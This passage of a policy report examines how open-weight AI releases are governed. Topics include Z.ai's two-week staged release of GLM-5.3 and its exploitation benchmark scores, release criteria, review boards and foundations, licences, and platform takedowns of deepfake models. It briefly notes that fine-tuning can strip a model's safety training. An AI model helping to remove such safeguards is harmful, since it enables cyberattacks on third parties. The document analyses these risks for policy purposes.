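### GLM-5.3: a delay of two weeks

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would publish the weights two weeks later, after further safety evaluation, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). This was the first prominent use of staged release by a Chinese open-weight developer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai said publicly that it wanted time to test and strengthen its controls because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

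On the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai lists the results behind this concern. All of the figures are its own.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws), score | 77.2 | 84.5 | 83.8 | 83.6 |
| ExploitBench (turning flaws into attacks), score | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym, tasks solved out of 869 within six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

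GLM-5.3 matched the two closed models at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them. Z.ai adjusted the ExploitGym time limit for each model's speed, so the six hours are not actual elapsed time.

GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 share the same base model, so the whole improvement came from post-training, which is further training of an existing model for particular skills. Z.ai calls the hacking ability "emergent" and says it grew faster than expected. However, Axios reports that the company had deliberately let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so some gain was predictable.

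The result also suggests that worst-case tests may find little room for improvement only because the testers didn't find the right training. Wallace and colleagues got almost no improvement in hacking from further training, while Z.ai more than doubled its ExploitBench score without a new base model. Z.ai may have used far more computing power and better data than OpenAI's imagined attacker, but anyone could already download GLM-5.2, so a group with enough skill and money could have tried the same.

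During the two weeks, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled settings. Tse and colleagues say wider access through an API followed, though accounts differ on whether the API was already open on launch day. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) says Z.ai published the weights on 28 August, while *GLM-5.3* by the Italian company noze gives 25 August, three days before Z.ai's own deadline. The model card doesn't describe what the partners tested, what they found or what Z.ai changed in response. Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the delay achieved.

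Z.ai announced the publication date before the evaluation had finished, which suggests that it expected to publish, though a company can still miss such a date if the results are bad. Z.ai chose the tests, the partners and the length of the delay, and then decided that the model had passed. It also co-authored the framework by Tse and colleagues that cites the GLM-5.3 release as a practical example of staged access.

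Z.ai also changed the licence. It had promoted GLM-5.2's standard MIT licence as having "no regional limits", according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2*. The GLM-5.3 licence is close to MIT, but a company that sells access to models must pass a security review before any commercial use if it and its affiliates earn more than $10 billion in 12 months. Z.ai decides the scope and method of the review, within reason, according to the clause quoted in the AI newsletter Interconnects.

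The clause covers the biggest cloud companies, which have their own security teams, but not small hosting firms or anyone who downloads the model for private use. An attacker would ignore it. Interconnects discusses it alongside commercial terms such as MiniMax's, which require companies above a certain revenue to sign an agreement. Z.ai may have had commercial reasons as well as safety ones, since a review gives it some influence over rivals that want to sell its model.

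The launch quickly drew criticism. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models whose hacking skills are at or near the best available, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their strongest models for cybersecurity work, whereas Z.ai's restrictions ended when it published the weights. Z.ai acknowledged on X that it would then have no control over how people used or modified the model.

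OpenAI took a similar approach in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a model that could write plausible paragraphs, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full one to produce fake news and spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November, saying it had found no strong evidence of misuse. By then other researchers had published a copy of similar size, so OpenAI no longer controlled what people could obtain. The nine months gave outside researchers time to study how well people and software could detect the model's text. Two weeks gives much less time to prepare for a model whose danger lies in software flaws that people must find and repair one by one.

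### Which zone was GLM-5.3 in?

The framework of Tse and colleagues gives a way to examine the decision, though it has no numerical thresholds.

| Dimension | What is known about GLM-5.3 | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment environment | Anyone can download it, and Z.ai can't monitor its use | Whether hosting platforms and serving companies would restrict misuse |
| Threat source | It has 753 billion parameters, and the smallest compressed copy takes up 217 GB | How many hostile groups have the machines, and how many others could rent access |
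| Enabling capability | Its exploitation scores more than doubled but remain below those of the best closed models | Which score is dangerous, and how much an attacker could add by further training |
| Societal resilience | Partners had up to two weeks' warning, and Z.ai offers to scan open-source projects for flaws | Whether defenders can repair software faster than attackers can exploit it |

Someone who favours release could put the model in the green zone because better closed models already existed and few attackers own the hardware to run it. Cornelißen observes that anyone who can afford the machines could also have paid $20 for access to a commercial model. The defensive benefits are also substantial. Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws are critical or high in severity.

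A sceptic could rate the model red on the same evidence. The provider of a commercial model can close a suspicious account, but nobody can shut down a copy on an attacker's own server. Only one group of attackers needs to own the machines to run it, and the finding of 2,400 flaws suggests that attackers could find many more. Anthropic's test in September, after the release, also put the model not far behind Claude Mythos Preview. The wording of the criteria leaves room for argument about whether this amounts to a red line.

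Z.ai gave vetted partners access before releasing the weights, which fits the yellow zone. But these staged measures lapse once the weights are out. Tse and colleagues point out that safety training is then the only remaining safeguard, and that a few steps of fine-tuning can often remove it. To move from yellow to full publication, a developer should therefore be able to show that the risk is acceptable even without safeguards, as the green zone requires. The model card has no results for a version of the model trained to be harmful.

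The framework still helps because it identifies the evidence a critic should ask for. It treats a change in post-training as a reason to test again, and Z.ai did delay for that purpose. But it can't bring two people who disagree about how much risk to accept to the same verdict.

### When small steps add up

Developers have relied most heavily on marginal risk. It was part of OpenAI's case for releasing gpt-oss and the main question for Inkling. Its weakness is that every release raises the baseline for the next one.

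Suppose developers agree to publish a model only if it scores no more than 5 points above the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. The best open model now scores 40, and experts consider 70 dangerous. One developer publishes a model that scores 45, the next publishes one that scores 50, and so on. After six releases the best open model scores 70, although every developer followed the rule.

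Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider absolute risk, because a series of modest releases could otherwise reach the High level without any single large step. Tse and colleagues similarly advise developers to review periodically whether the combined trend calls for a different threshold. In the example, a fixed limit below 70 would stop the sixth release, whatever the earlier models scored.

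In a case described by the Centre for Future Generations, Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. That July, DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, outperformed Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks didn't measure weapons risk, so the result doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous. But if developers measure their models against what is already public, the least cautious developer sets the standard for the rest.

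Defenders of the marginal-risk criterion reply that withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equivalent, and deprives users of the benefits of open weights. Tse and colleagues accept that a model which only reproduces cheap, widely available abilities adds very little risk. Thinking Machines similarly argues that Inkling gives attackers nothing new, because defenders already face models at least as strong.

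A second reply is that defenses change as well as the baseline. Defenders repair software and build better tools between releases, so a score of 60 may be less dangerous next year than it is now. On this view, a fixed limit could become needlessly strict. Thinking Machines relies on this argument when it suggests that a developer can publish later what it holds back today.

The first reply is convincing for a model that only matches what is already public, but much less so for one that surpasses it. Its strength also depends on which models count as available. On CyberGym, GLM-5.3 was level with closed models that anyone could pay to use, so it added little. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4, while every other model in Z.ai's table except Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 40.0 or lower. This was a large step up from other open models. OpenAI included o3 in its study of gpt-oss for a similar reason,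 but a closed model is an imperfect baseline because its provider can detect and block misuse.

Tse and colleagues have the same difficulty when they match the amount of testing to a model's distance from the best closed model. A release well below that level needs only simplified evaluation. As closed models improve, "well below" will include increasingly powerful open models, so testing could decrease while their abilities grow. The red lines are meant to prevent this, but they must stay fixed as closed models improve. The second reply is harder to assess because Thinking Machines admits that it doesn't yet know how to measure whether defenders are ready.

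### Has a developer cancelled a release on its own criteria?

The documented cases of developers holding back open weights on safety grounds are mostly delays. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 by nine months and postponed gpt-oss during the summer of 2025, and GLM-5.3 was delayed by about two weeks. All three were eventually released. The GLM-5.3 delay let partners examine the model before attackers had it, but none of these cases shows that a developer would permanently withhold weights because of its own test results.

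Meta kept Muse Wonder closed, partly for security reasons, and Alibaba withheld Qwen 3.7 Max, but these were choices about which products to open. A cancellation in the stricter sense would require a developer to plan an open release, test the model against criteria written beforehand, and abandon the release because the model failed them.

Criteria could easily stop a release without the public knowing. A developer that tests a model before announcing it can drop the release without telling anyone, and competitors or investors might take an announcement as a sign of failure. The public record is therefore poor evidence of how often criteria stop a release, though it is better evidence of how little developers disclose. Meta, for example, published Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework, according to the Centre for Future Generations, and that framework didn't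 commit it to publish one.

Outsiders could more easily tell whether release criteria have held back a model if developers stated in advance which results would prevent publication. Wallace and colleagues used a defined High level, which is a start, but they treat the evaluation as one input to a broader decision. Thinking Machines says it plans to publish stop conditions along with its evaluations and access rules. Z.ai has promised to release the weights of GLM-5.4 after safety hardening, and it could publish the conditions for that release before it announces the result.

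## Can communities and foundations run release decisions?

Z.ai alone decided that GLM-5.3 was ready for release. Four years earlier, in May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford had suggested a way to share such judgements. *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms* proposed a foundation models review board that would advise developers on who should get access to their models. "Foundation model" is Stanford's term for a large model that others adapt to many tasks, and is unrelated to non-profit foundations.

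### A board that could only advise

Liang and colleagues had two worries about leaving each developer to set its own policy. One developer can do serious harm by publishing an unsafe model, however careful the others are, and developers who work separately each have to discover the same problems. The first risk grows with the number of developers. If five companies each hold an equally dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

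The board would include people from universities, companies and civil society who understood the technology or its social effects. Liang and colleagues thought that the public would rightly distrust a board dominated by developers, but that a board without any might achieve little and lose touch with practice. They asked for a balance and left open the number of seats and the method of appointment. The work would go in five steps:

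1. A developer publishes a call for proposals that names the available models and the research it considers most urgent.
2. A researcher sends in two or three pages on the aims of the project, the access and computing it needs, and how to manage ethical and security risks.
3. The board's chairs give the proposal to at least three members, one of them from the developer. They can question the researcher, and the chairs then recommend approval, rejection or deferral.
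4. The developer makes the final decision.
5. If the answer is yes, the developer gives the researcher access.

Suppose a researcher asks for a model's weights to find out whether the model repeats private data from its training text. The reviewers could suggest that she use the weights on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor and stop the experiments. Each decision would concern one person, one purpose and one kind of access, and Liang and colleagues expected general norms to develop from many such cases.

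A developer could overrule the board, though the wider community would be able to see that it had. The procedure also covered only researchers' access. For public access, Liang and colleagues recommended a waiting period and a safety standard that the model must meet, but they didn't say how the board would decide whether it had.

People then at Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta commented on the proposal, so the idea was known inside the largest developers. No such board had a part in the releases of gpt-oss, Inkling or GLM-5.3, as their developers describe them, and in 2024 Bateman and colleagues found that companies still made these decisions largely in private. The closest example is Thinking Machines' use of four outside testers, but the company chose them itself. The proposal offered developers advice and help from researchers, but a developer that ignored it lost very little.

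### Four projects that worked in the open

A community that builds its own model doesn't need to persuade a company to share the release decision. BigScience, the largest attempt, ran from 2021 to 2022 and produced BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters. The company Hugging Face coordinated it, and the French government subsidised time on the Jean Zay supercomputer. The organisers first invited 200 to 300 people and then opened the project to anyone, which brought in more than 1,000 volunteers from over 250 organisations.

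The volunteers formed working groups on subjects such as data and modelling, so many outsiders helped choose the training text and design the model. They had much less power over the final decisions. Linåker, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, report that between 12 and 45 Hugging Face employees worked on the project full time, that only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators, and that the company's chief scientific officer made the final decisions.

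BigScience tried to limit misuse of BLOOM through the Responsible AI License. It forbids a list of uses, such as spreading false information to harm others or giving medical advice, and requires anyone who distributes a derivative to pass the list on. Xu and colleagues' measurements suggest that such restrictions soon disappear from view as others modify a model. Most of BigScience's own projects have since ended, though other developers later added languages to BLOOM. Linåker and colleagues describe BLOOM's governance as informal and spread across everyone who uses it. That leaves nobody in particular responsible for correcting a fault.

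BigCode, which Hugging Face ran with the software company ServiceNow, built models that write computer code. A BigScience participant whom Linåker and colleagues interviewed called it a successor that had learned from BigScience, with a clearer direction from the start and fewer experimental working groups. Programmers outside the project who didn't consent to the use of their code could ask BigCode to remove it from the training data, but they had no say over whether BigCode published the finished model.

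An interviewee from EleutherAI, the non-profit behind the Pythia models, said that its staff value outside opinions on its two main software libraries but "at the end of the day" make the decisions themselves, because thousands of people rely on the code. Volunteers organise their own projects on the group's Discord chat server, and sometimes lead an official one when the staff have no time. The interviewee was discussing software, but nothing in this arrangement suggests that volunteers vote on models either. Outsiders check Pythia after its release, using the data and checkpoints that EleutherAI publishes.

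Marin, a self-described open lab that began in 2025 with Percy Liang of the Stanford proposal among its leaders, has done its research in public on GitHub from the first day. Contributors propose changes to the code that trains a model, and others comment on them before they take effect. This lets people review the training recipe line by line, which they can't do with a model's weights. A reviewer could spot a dubious dataset before anyone trained on it. The recipe doesn't reveal everything the finished model will be able to do, so someone would still have to test the model before release.

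The same EleutherAI interviewee thought poorly of how BigScience made decisions and said that committees are "very inefficient ways to reach consensus". That is a serious problem for day-to-day research, because a training run can't wait for a thousand people to agree on every setting. Slow decisions are less of a problem when publishing the weights, and may be more valuable, because publication happens once per model and can't be reversed.

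### What 14 projects had in common

Linåker and colleagues wanted to know how typical such arrangements are. They interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, and a second researcher checked the coding of every transcript. They drew candidates from the 250 most-downloaded text models among those that met a minimum level of reuse. None of the projects on that list was community-led, so they added several community-led projects they already knew. The sample can therefore show how community projects work, but it exaggerates their share of the field.

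They found five forms of organisation:

| Form | Examples | Who decides | What outsiders do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | Meta's Llama, Hugging Face's SmolLM | The company | Selected partners help before release; others comment and adapt the model afterwards |
| One research institute | Ai2's OLMo, AI Singapore's SEA-LION | The institute, with some influence from funders and partners | Mostly work under contract, in AI Singapore's case |
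| Several institutions | OpenGPT-X, with ten German organisations | The partners, under a grant agreement | Little, as each partner has a set task |
| Volunteers with a non-profit sponsor | EleutherAI's Pythia, the Polish model Bielik | A core group employed by the non-profit or close to it | Collect data, judge answers and run side projects |
| Volunteers with a company sponsor | BigScience's BLOOM | Working groups, with the company having the last word | Join the working groups |

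Outsiders can contribute to all five forms, but a company, an institute or a small core group keeps control of the model. The interviews fit earlier research, which described most open language models as developed first and released later, with little collaboration in between. An interviewee from Ai2 called pre-training methods "a very closely guarded secret" across the field. Even Ai2, which publishes its data, has to settle the scope of a partnership before experiments begin, because a late partner would change the whole plan. Linåker and colleagues borrow Eric Raymond's distinction between the cathedral, which a closed group builds, and the bazaar, where anyone can join in. Open-source programs tend to follow one approach or the other, whereas models usually move from the first to the second when they are released.

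Some projects use volunteers for work that resembles review. Bielik comes from the SpeakLeash Foundation, a Polish non-profit with over 3,500 passive members on Discord and about 100 active ones. Members gave more than 60,000 responses to a survey on toxic language, but the founders still make the critical decisions about training. AI Singapore gives partners early versions of its model to test, and Hugging Face shared the weights of SmolLM with start-ups before release. In principle, these partners could warn of a danger, but the developer decides how to respond.

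Safety hardly came up in the interviews, which Linåker and colleagues call striking given how close open models had come to closed ones. They asked about collaboration, motives and governance, so interviewees may have had safety procedures that they didn't mention. But interviewees who described their projects' governance in detail evidently didn't see a safety decision before release as a main part of it. One of the four researchers works for Hugging Face, which built one of the 14 models and coordinated another, so their favourable view of grassroots projects calls for some caution, though the study also reports how much power Hugging Face kept.

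### What the theory of shared resources adds

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed together for generations, without private owners or government control. She found eight principles that the lasting ones tended to share. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies them to AI. Copying model weights, unlike catching fish, leaves just as many for everyone else. He argues that weights can still be a commons, a resource that a community manages under its own rules, because the work of documenting, hosting and maintaining them is scarce.

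Set beside the interviews, the eight principles look like this:

| Ostrom's principle | What it would mean for a model | What the community projects had |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who belongs and what they share | Members while building; none after release, when anyone can download |
| Rules that suit local conditions and match benefits with contributions | Users help with the upkeep | Volunteers gave data and time; people who download owe nothing |
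| Collective choice | The people affected can change the rules | Much discussion, with the last word elsewhere |
| Monitoring | Members, or people answerable to them, keep watch | Public data and records, but no view of private use |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties increase with the offence | Almost none |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Members have somewhere to take a complaint | Working groups and chat servers, for as long as they last |
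| Recognition by the authorities | The law lets the community govern itself | Non-profits and licences |
| Nested organisation | Small groups work within larger ones | Working groups under a coordinator |

Garrido-Merchán rates BLOOM more generously, as strong on boundaries, collective choice and monitoring, and finds sanctions the least developed function across all kinds of shared AI resource. He scored these himself on a four-point scale and calls the result a map rather than a measurement. The rating for collective choice is hard to reconcile with Linåker and colleagues' account, in which a company officer could overrule the volunteers. A thousand people helped to make BLOOM, but that doesn't mean they all had a say in what to do with it. The rating for monitoring has better support, because researchers could calculate the carbon emissions of BLOOM's training and hardware, about 50 tonnes,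 which they can't do for most commercial models.

Graduated sanctions are weak because the usual last resort is exclusion, and nobody can exclude a person who already has the weights. A fishing community can warn a member, then fine him, and finally ban his boat. The makers of BLOOM can object when someone breaks the licence, and could sue, but a lawsuit is expensive and its result uncertain. They could also refuse that person early access to their next model, but this works only if there will be a next model and the person wants it.

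Clear boundaries have a similar problem. The weights have a defined group of holders only until release, so a community can set and enforce rules mainly before release, when Linåker and colleagues found that developers collaborate least.

Ostrom's theory also fits harms to a community's own members better than harms to outsiders. When a fisherman takes too much, the other fishermen bear the loss and have both the motive and the right to stop him. But when someone uses an open model to attack a hospital, the victims may never have heard of the project. Users' own rules can keep a model well documented and maintained, but they give users no strong reason to withhold it to protect outsiders. A community that wanted to decide on releases would have to give outsiders some representation, as Liang and colleagues meant to do by including civil society on their board.

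### What foundations decide about models

Software foundations have spent the past few years on what people may call a model and what they may do with it, rather than on whether it should be released. The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework sorts models into three classes according to how much of the code, data and documentation a developer has published under open licences. A model in a high class gives reviewers a lot to inspect, but its class is not evidence that publishing it was wise, since a dangerous model published with its full training recipe would be in the top class.

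The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the definition of open-source software, finished its Open Source AI Definition in late 2024. The main dispute was over training data. TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports that early drafts called for the data itself, while the final version accepts detailed information instead when a developer can't share the data. Michael Dolan, who heads legal programmes at the Linux Foundation, defends the compromise, arguing that developers often have no right to distribute what they train on and that a stricter rule would exclude nearly everyone. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, sees strong arguments that the data is the equivalent of source code.

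The compromise hasn't brought many models under the definition. According to TechTarget, an analyst at the research firm RedMonk surveyed 68 models in May 2026 and counted 40 that were open in some way, none of which qualified as open-source AI. Half of the 40 were open-weight models, and the other half had weights that people could download only on restrictive terms. So few developers seek the open-source AI label that it has little influence on how they release their models.

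The Linux Foundation's licence has had more success. OpenMDW, short for Open Model, Data and Weights, is a single short text that covers everything a developer publishes with a model. A user may do anything with the material as long as copies include the licence and the original notices. Anyone who sues over patents or copyright in the model loses the right to use it, unless the other side sued first. The licence does not restrict the text or images the model generates. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced version 1.1 and Nvidia's plan to use it for four model families. By the end of August the project's own count, in OpenMDW (2026), had reached 48 groups of releases from 12 publishers.

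Dolan (2026) explains in *For Approval* that OpenMDW is meant to help academic researchers who wanted to follow the Model Openness Framework but couldn't work out which licence belonged on which part of a release. Software licences rely on copyright, and Dolan told TechTarget that weights are basically data with nothing in them to copyright. OpenMDW therefore grants rights under patent, database and trade-secret law as well. If he is right, licensors who use restrictive licences such as BLOOM's would have to rely more on contract law to stop a harmful use.

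Unlike BLOOM's licence, OpenMDW doesn't restrict how a model is used. An open-source licence may not discriminate between fields of use, so the OSI can't approve one that forbids surveillance or weapons work. A developer who wants the open-source label therefore has to give up use restrictions as a way of limiting harm. These restrictions were weak anyway, but without them the decision to publish is almost the only safeguard the developer controls.

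### How the OSI reviews a licence

Dolan submitted OpenMDW to the OSI on 13 August 2026, and the review that followed is a good example of what an open-source institution does well. It took place on a public mailing list where anyone could read the arguments. The reviewers had written criteria to apply, and the OSI's board decides the outcome.

Much of the argument was about which criteria applied. *For Approval* (Fontana, 2026) quotes the lawyer McCoy Smith, who held that a licence for AI must satisfy both the OSI's software definition and its AI definition, and that the standard is otherwise the same. Dolan quotes Fontana's warning to the OSI not to call OpenMDW an AI licence and judge it more loosely, because people would also use it for ordinary software. Fontana also objects to the clause on lawsuits. He told TechTarget that some programmers believe AI developers misused their code as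 training data, and might dislike a licence that penalises them for suing over copyright.

The OSI can also reject a licence without showing that it breaks a particular rule. A former board member recalls in the same discussion, *For Approval*, that this guideline was added after experienced submitters argued that the OSI had to approve any licence it couldn't fault on a specific point. An Apache member who vetoes a change, by contrast, must give a technical reason. The OSI's wider discretion helps it deal with applicants who follow the letter of the rules, but also makes its decisions harder to predict.

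RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* described OpenMDW's approval as uncertain in early September. By then the discussion had passed 90 messages, and objections to the licence's definitions and to what triggers the loss of rights could still have defeated it. Nvidia and the other publishers were already releasing models under OpenMDW, so approval would affect what they could call the licence more than whether they used it.

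A comparable review of a model before release would be much harder. The OpenMDW reviewers could each form an opinion by reading about one page of text. A refusal by the OSI also doesn't keep a model from the public, because the developer can still publish it the same day under the same licence, just without the OSI's label.

### Could a foundation hold the weights?

A few non-profits, including Ai2, EleutherAI and the SpeakLeash Foundation, already publish models, but they develop these models themselves and decide on releases much as a company would, though with different motives. A closer equivalent to the Apache Software Foundation would be a neutral body that holds weights on behalf of several contributors and releases new versions under common rules.

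RWKV, a family of language models, is the best candidate for a project with foundation-run release decisions. The LF AI & Data Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, hosts it, and Linåker and colleagues give it as their example of a neutral, collectively owned steward. They didn't interview its developers, though, and hosting alone doesn't show whether anyone at the foundation reviews new versions before release. The Open Model Initiative, a group of companies and volunteers working on openly licensed image generators, also gained a neutral host when it joined the Linux Foundation in 2024. Linåker and colleagues describe no member votes on releases in the 14 projects they did study.

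The interviews suggest several reasons. Companies build products on their models and regard the training methods as secrets, so they are reluctant to hand over either. Projects without a company depend on others for computing power, and whoever arranges it gains influence, as Hugging Face did in BigScience. The people who gather around a model also tend to move on to a newer one soon after its release. Apache can give binding votes to a committee because its members stay with a project for years, but a committee for a two-year-old model might have nobody left.

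A foundation's say over a release also depends on when it gets involved. Contributors to an Apache project submit code before a release, so the project can decide whether to release it. A company that donated an already public model to a foundation would be handing over the name, the documentation and perhaps the job of producing the next version, but it would already have published the weights, which can't be undone. To have any say over publication, the foundation would need access to the weights beforehand and a promise from the developer to accept its decision.

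If a developer made that promise, Apache's voting rules would need to change. Apache lets a majority publish over one member's objection because a later version can repair the damage, but that reason doesn't apply to weights. Suppose five reviewers examine a model, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it, whether or not it should be released. The table shows how often they would make each kind of mistake if their errors were independent.

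| Votes needed to publish | Dangerous model published | Safe model held back |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single reviewer would approve 10% of dangerous models and reject 10% of safe ones, so even a simple majority vote is a large improvement. Requiring four votes makes the release of a dangerous model, which nobody can undo, nearly 20 times rarer than under a simple majority. It also holds back one safe model in 12, but the developer can resubmit that model with better evidence. Unanimity would block so many safe models that developers would probably stop submitting them.

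These figures depend heavily on the reviewers' independence. If all five rely on the developer's own test results, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and five votes will be little more reliable than one. Liang and colleagues wanted reviewers from different institutions and disciplines, which helps, but the reviewers would also need to run at least some of their own tests, which takes money and early access to the weights.

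### Who pays the foundations

Some of a foundation's funders also make the models it would judge. In June 2026 the Open Source Initiative (2026) launched a two-year fellowship on open-source AI with money from Red Hat, Amazon Web Services, Google, Automattic and Mozilla. The fellow's first tasks include analysing models released since its definition of open-source AI came out, and the announcement gives Google's Gemma 4 as an example. Duke University is a partner in the research, which gives the fellow some distance from the sponsors, but a finding that Gemma falls short of the definition would still be awkward for everyone involved.

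The Linux Foundation is closer to the industry. It developed OpenMDW with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others, according to TechTarget, and each company that pays for its highest level of membership appoints a director to its board. It also signed the July 2026 letter in defence of open weights, which had 235 corporate signatories by the end of that week, according to RedMonk. RedMonk's clients include Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft. The Linux Foundation may well be right about open weights, but because it has campaigned for open release, it would have trouble persuading a sceptic that it had weighed a particular model impartially.

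Software foundations have ways of limiting sponsors' influence. At Apache only individuals can be members, and they elect the board, so a company can employ people who vote but can't hold a vote itself. In Linux Foundation projects, companies' money generally pays for events, staff and legal work, while the maintainers decide what goes into the code. A neutral body can also bring rivals together. The National Library of Norway, one of the 14 projects Linåker and colleagues studied, told them that competing organisations had cooperated through it because it couldn't favour any of them.

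These arrangements protect contributors from each other. They work when one company wants a feature and its rival doesn't, because their interests check each other and the foundation only has to be fair to both. But companies that sell chips, hosting or cloud services gain from almost any release of open weights, whoever makes the model, and the people who might be harmed aren't members. Companies that sell closed models may have the opposite interest, and could use a seat on a review board to delay a competitor. Giving every company an equal voice would balance Google against Nvidia, but it would still exclude people outside the industry, such as the staff and patients of a hospital attacked with the model.

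A board could reduce this problem by barring reviewers from voting on models from their own employer or its direct competitors, and reserving seats for people from hospitals, utilities or public health with no commercial stake. The Stanford design, by contrast, put the developer among the reviewers of each proposal. That did little harm when the board only advised on a researcher's project, but it would matter much more in a vote on publishing the weights.

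The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is reconsidering how it is governed. In December 2026, a working group of its board published an update, *Evolving How OSI Is Supervised*. The board says it wants transparent governance that suits both its bylaws and the needs of the field.

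## What can be controlled after the weights are published?

After a model's weights are published, hosting platforms and serving companies can still refuse to store or run it. They don't need the developer's cooperation to do this, unlike a review board that wants a say before a release. They can't recall the copies people already have, but they can make the model harder to find, help corrections reach its users, and notice some of the misuse.

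### What a hosting platform can do

In a 2024 submission to the US government, Hugging Face said a platform can respond to a risky model by adding warnings, steering users towards a safer model, restricting access, or removing the model if it breaks the platform's rules. An author can also "gate" a model, so that users must log in and share contact details before downloading it, and can choose to approve each request by hand. Gating records who downloaded the first copies but doesn't control what those people do with them, as the leak of the first Llama showed.

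When users flag a model as high risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less prominently, asking the owner to make it private, gating it, or disabling access. Users can also propose a "Not For All Audiences" label, which makes visitors click through a warning, but the model's owner has to accept the proposal.

Hugging Face's content policy, dated April 2025, also requires uploaders to take steps beforehand to minimise the risk that a model could produce child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived copy with commentary. Hugging Face can remove content or suspend accounts, and an uploader who disagrees can complain to the company or go to a certified outside body. It also shows users the results of a scan for malicious code before they download a model, according to *Hugging Face*, by the Australian online safety regulator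 eSafety. The scan protects the user's computer from harmful code packaged with the weights but doesn't test the model's answers.

In its 2024 submission, Hugging Face explained that platforms' rules apply to models, not to how people use them. These rules work best for models built for a harmful purpose, which the company compares to malware, and are much harder to apply to a general model that most people use harmlessly.

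A platform's decision also applies only to that platform. Chinese developers such as Z.ai publish on both Hugging Face and its Chinese counterpart, ModelScope, so both platforms would have to act to limit access to one of these models. ModelScope belongs to Alibaba, which is itself a leading developer of open weights. Developers can also release weights without a platform. In 2024 xAI released the weights of its Grok model as a torrent, which users download directly from each other, so there is no central page to correct or remove.

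### Civitai's ban and the copies that survived it

People use the site Civitai to share image and video models. Many are small adapters that make a general model reproduce one person's appearance, and some users have made sexual images of real people, mostly women, without their consent. In 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the site banned several kinds of sexual content and made material depicting real people harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

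Despite these changes, Civitai lost the processor that handled card payments for its credits and memberships, and it announced a pause in card payments from 23 May, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. That month it banned all models of real people, citing payment companies and new laws in the US and Europe, as 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* describes how Tensor.Art, a similar site, announced temporary restrictions under the same pressure.

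Civitai gave uploaders short notice before it removed the models, and hundreds of users on a Discord server organised to copy them. Civitai deleted at least 50,000. In July 2025 a reporter found more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face under names such as "Test model", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name didn't reveal them, so users had to enter a model's old name, link or hash on a separate website built by the archivists. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and every exact copy has the same one.

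The reporter found the copies using a list of hashes from two researchers at the University of Zurich. A platform could use such a list to block exact copies when someone uploads them, although changing a single weight would give the file a new hash.

Hugging Face bans sexual content created without consent, but it did not explicitly ban models of real people when the news site Transformer published *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. According to the article, Transformer sent Hugging Face links to models that clearly broke its rules, and the company removed some, left others and did not ban the most active uploaders. The company said its staff were always looking for such content and asked people to report it. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study that included Hugging Face, recommends that platforms enforce their rules more consistently and without waiting for complaints.

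The copies on Hugging Face amounted to about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that others may survive on users' computers, in private channels or on other sites. But someone now has to know about the archive to find a copy. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that obstacles like this meaningfully reduce harm without preventing it. This is plausible where the harm grows with the number of users, since many people will not bother to search. Such obstacles help much less with a model that a single capable attacker could use dangerously, because that attacker would take the trouble to find a copy.

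### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

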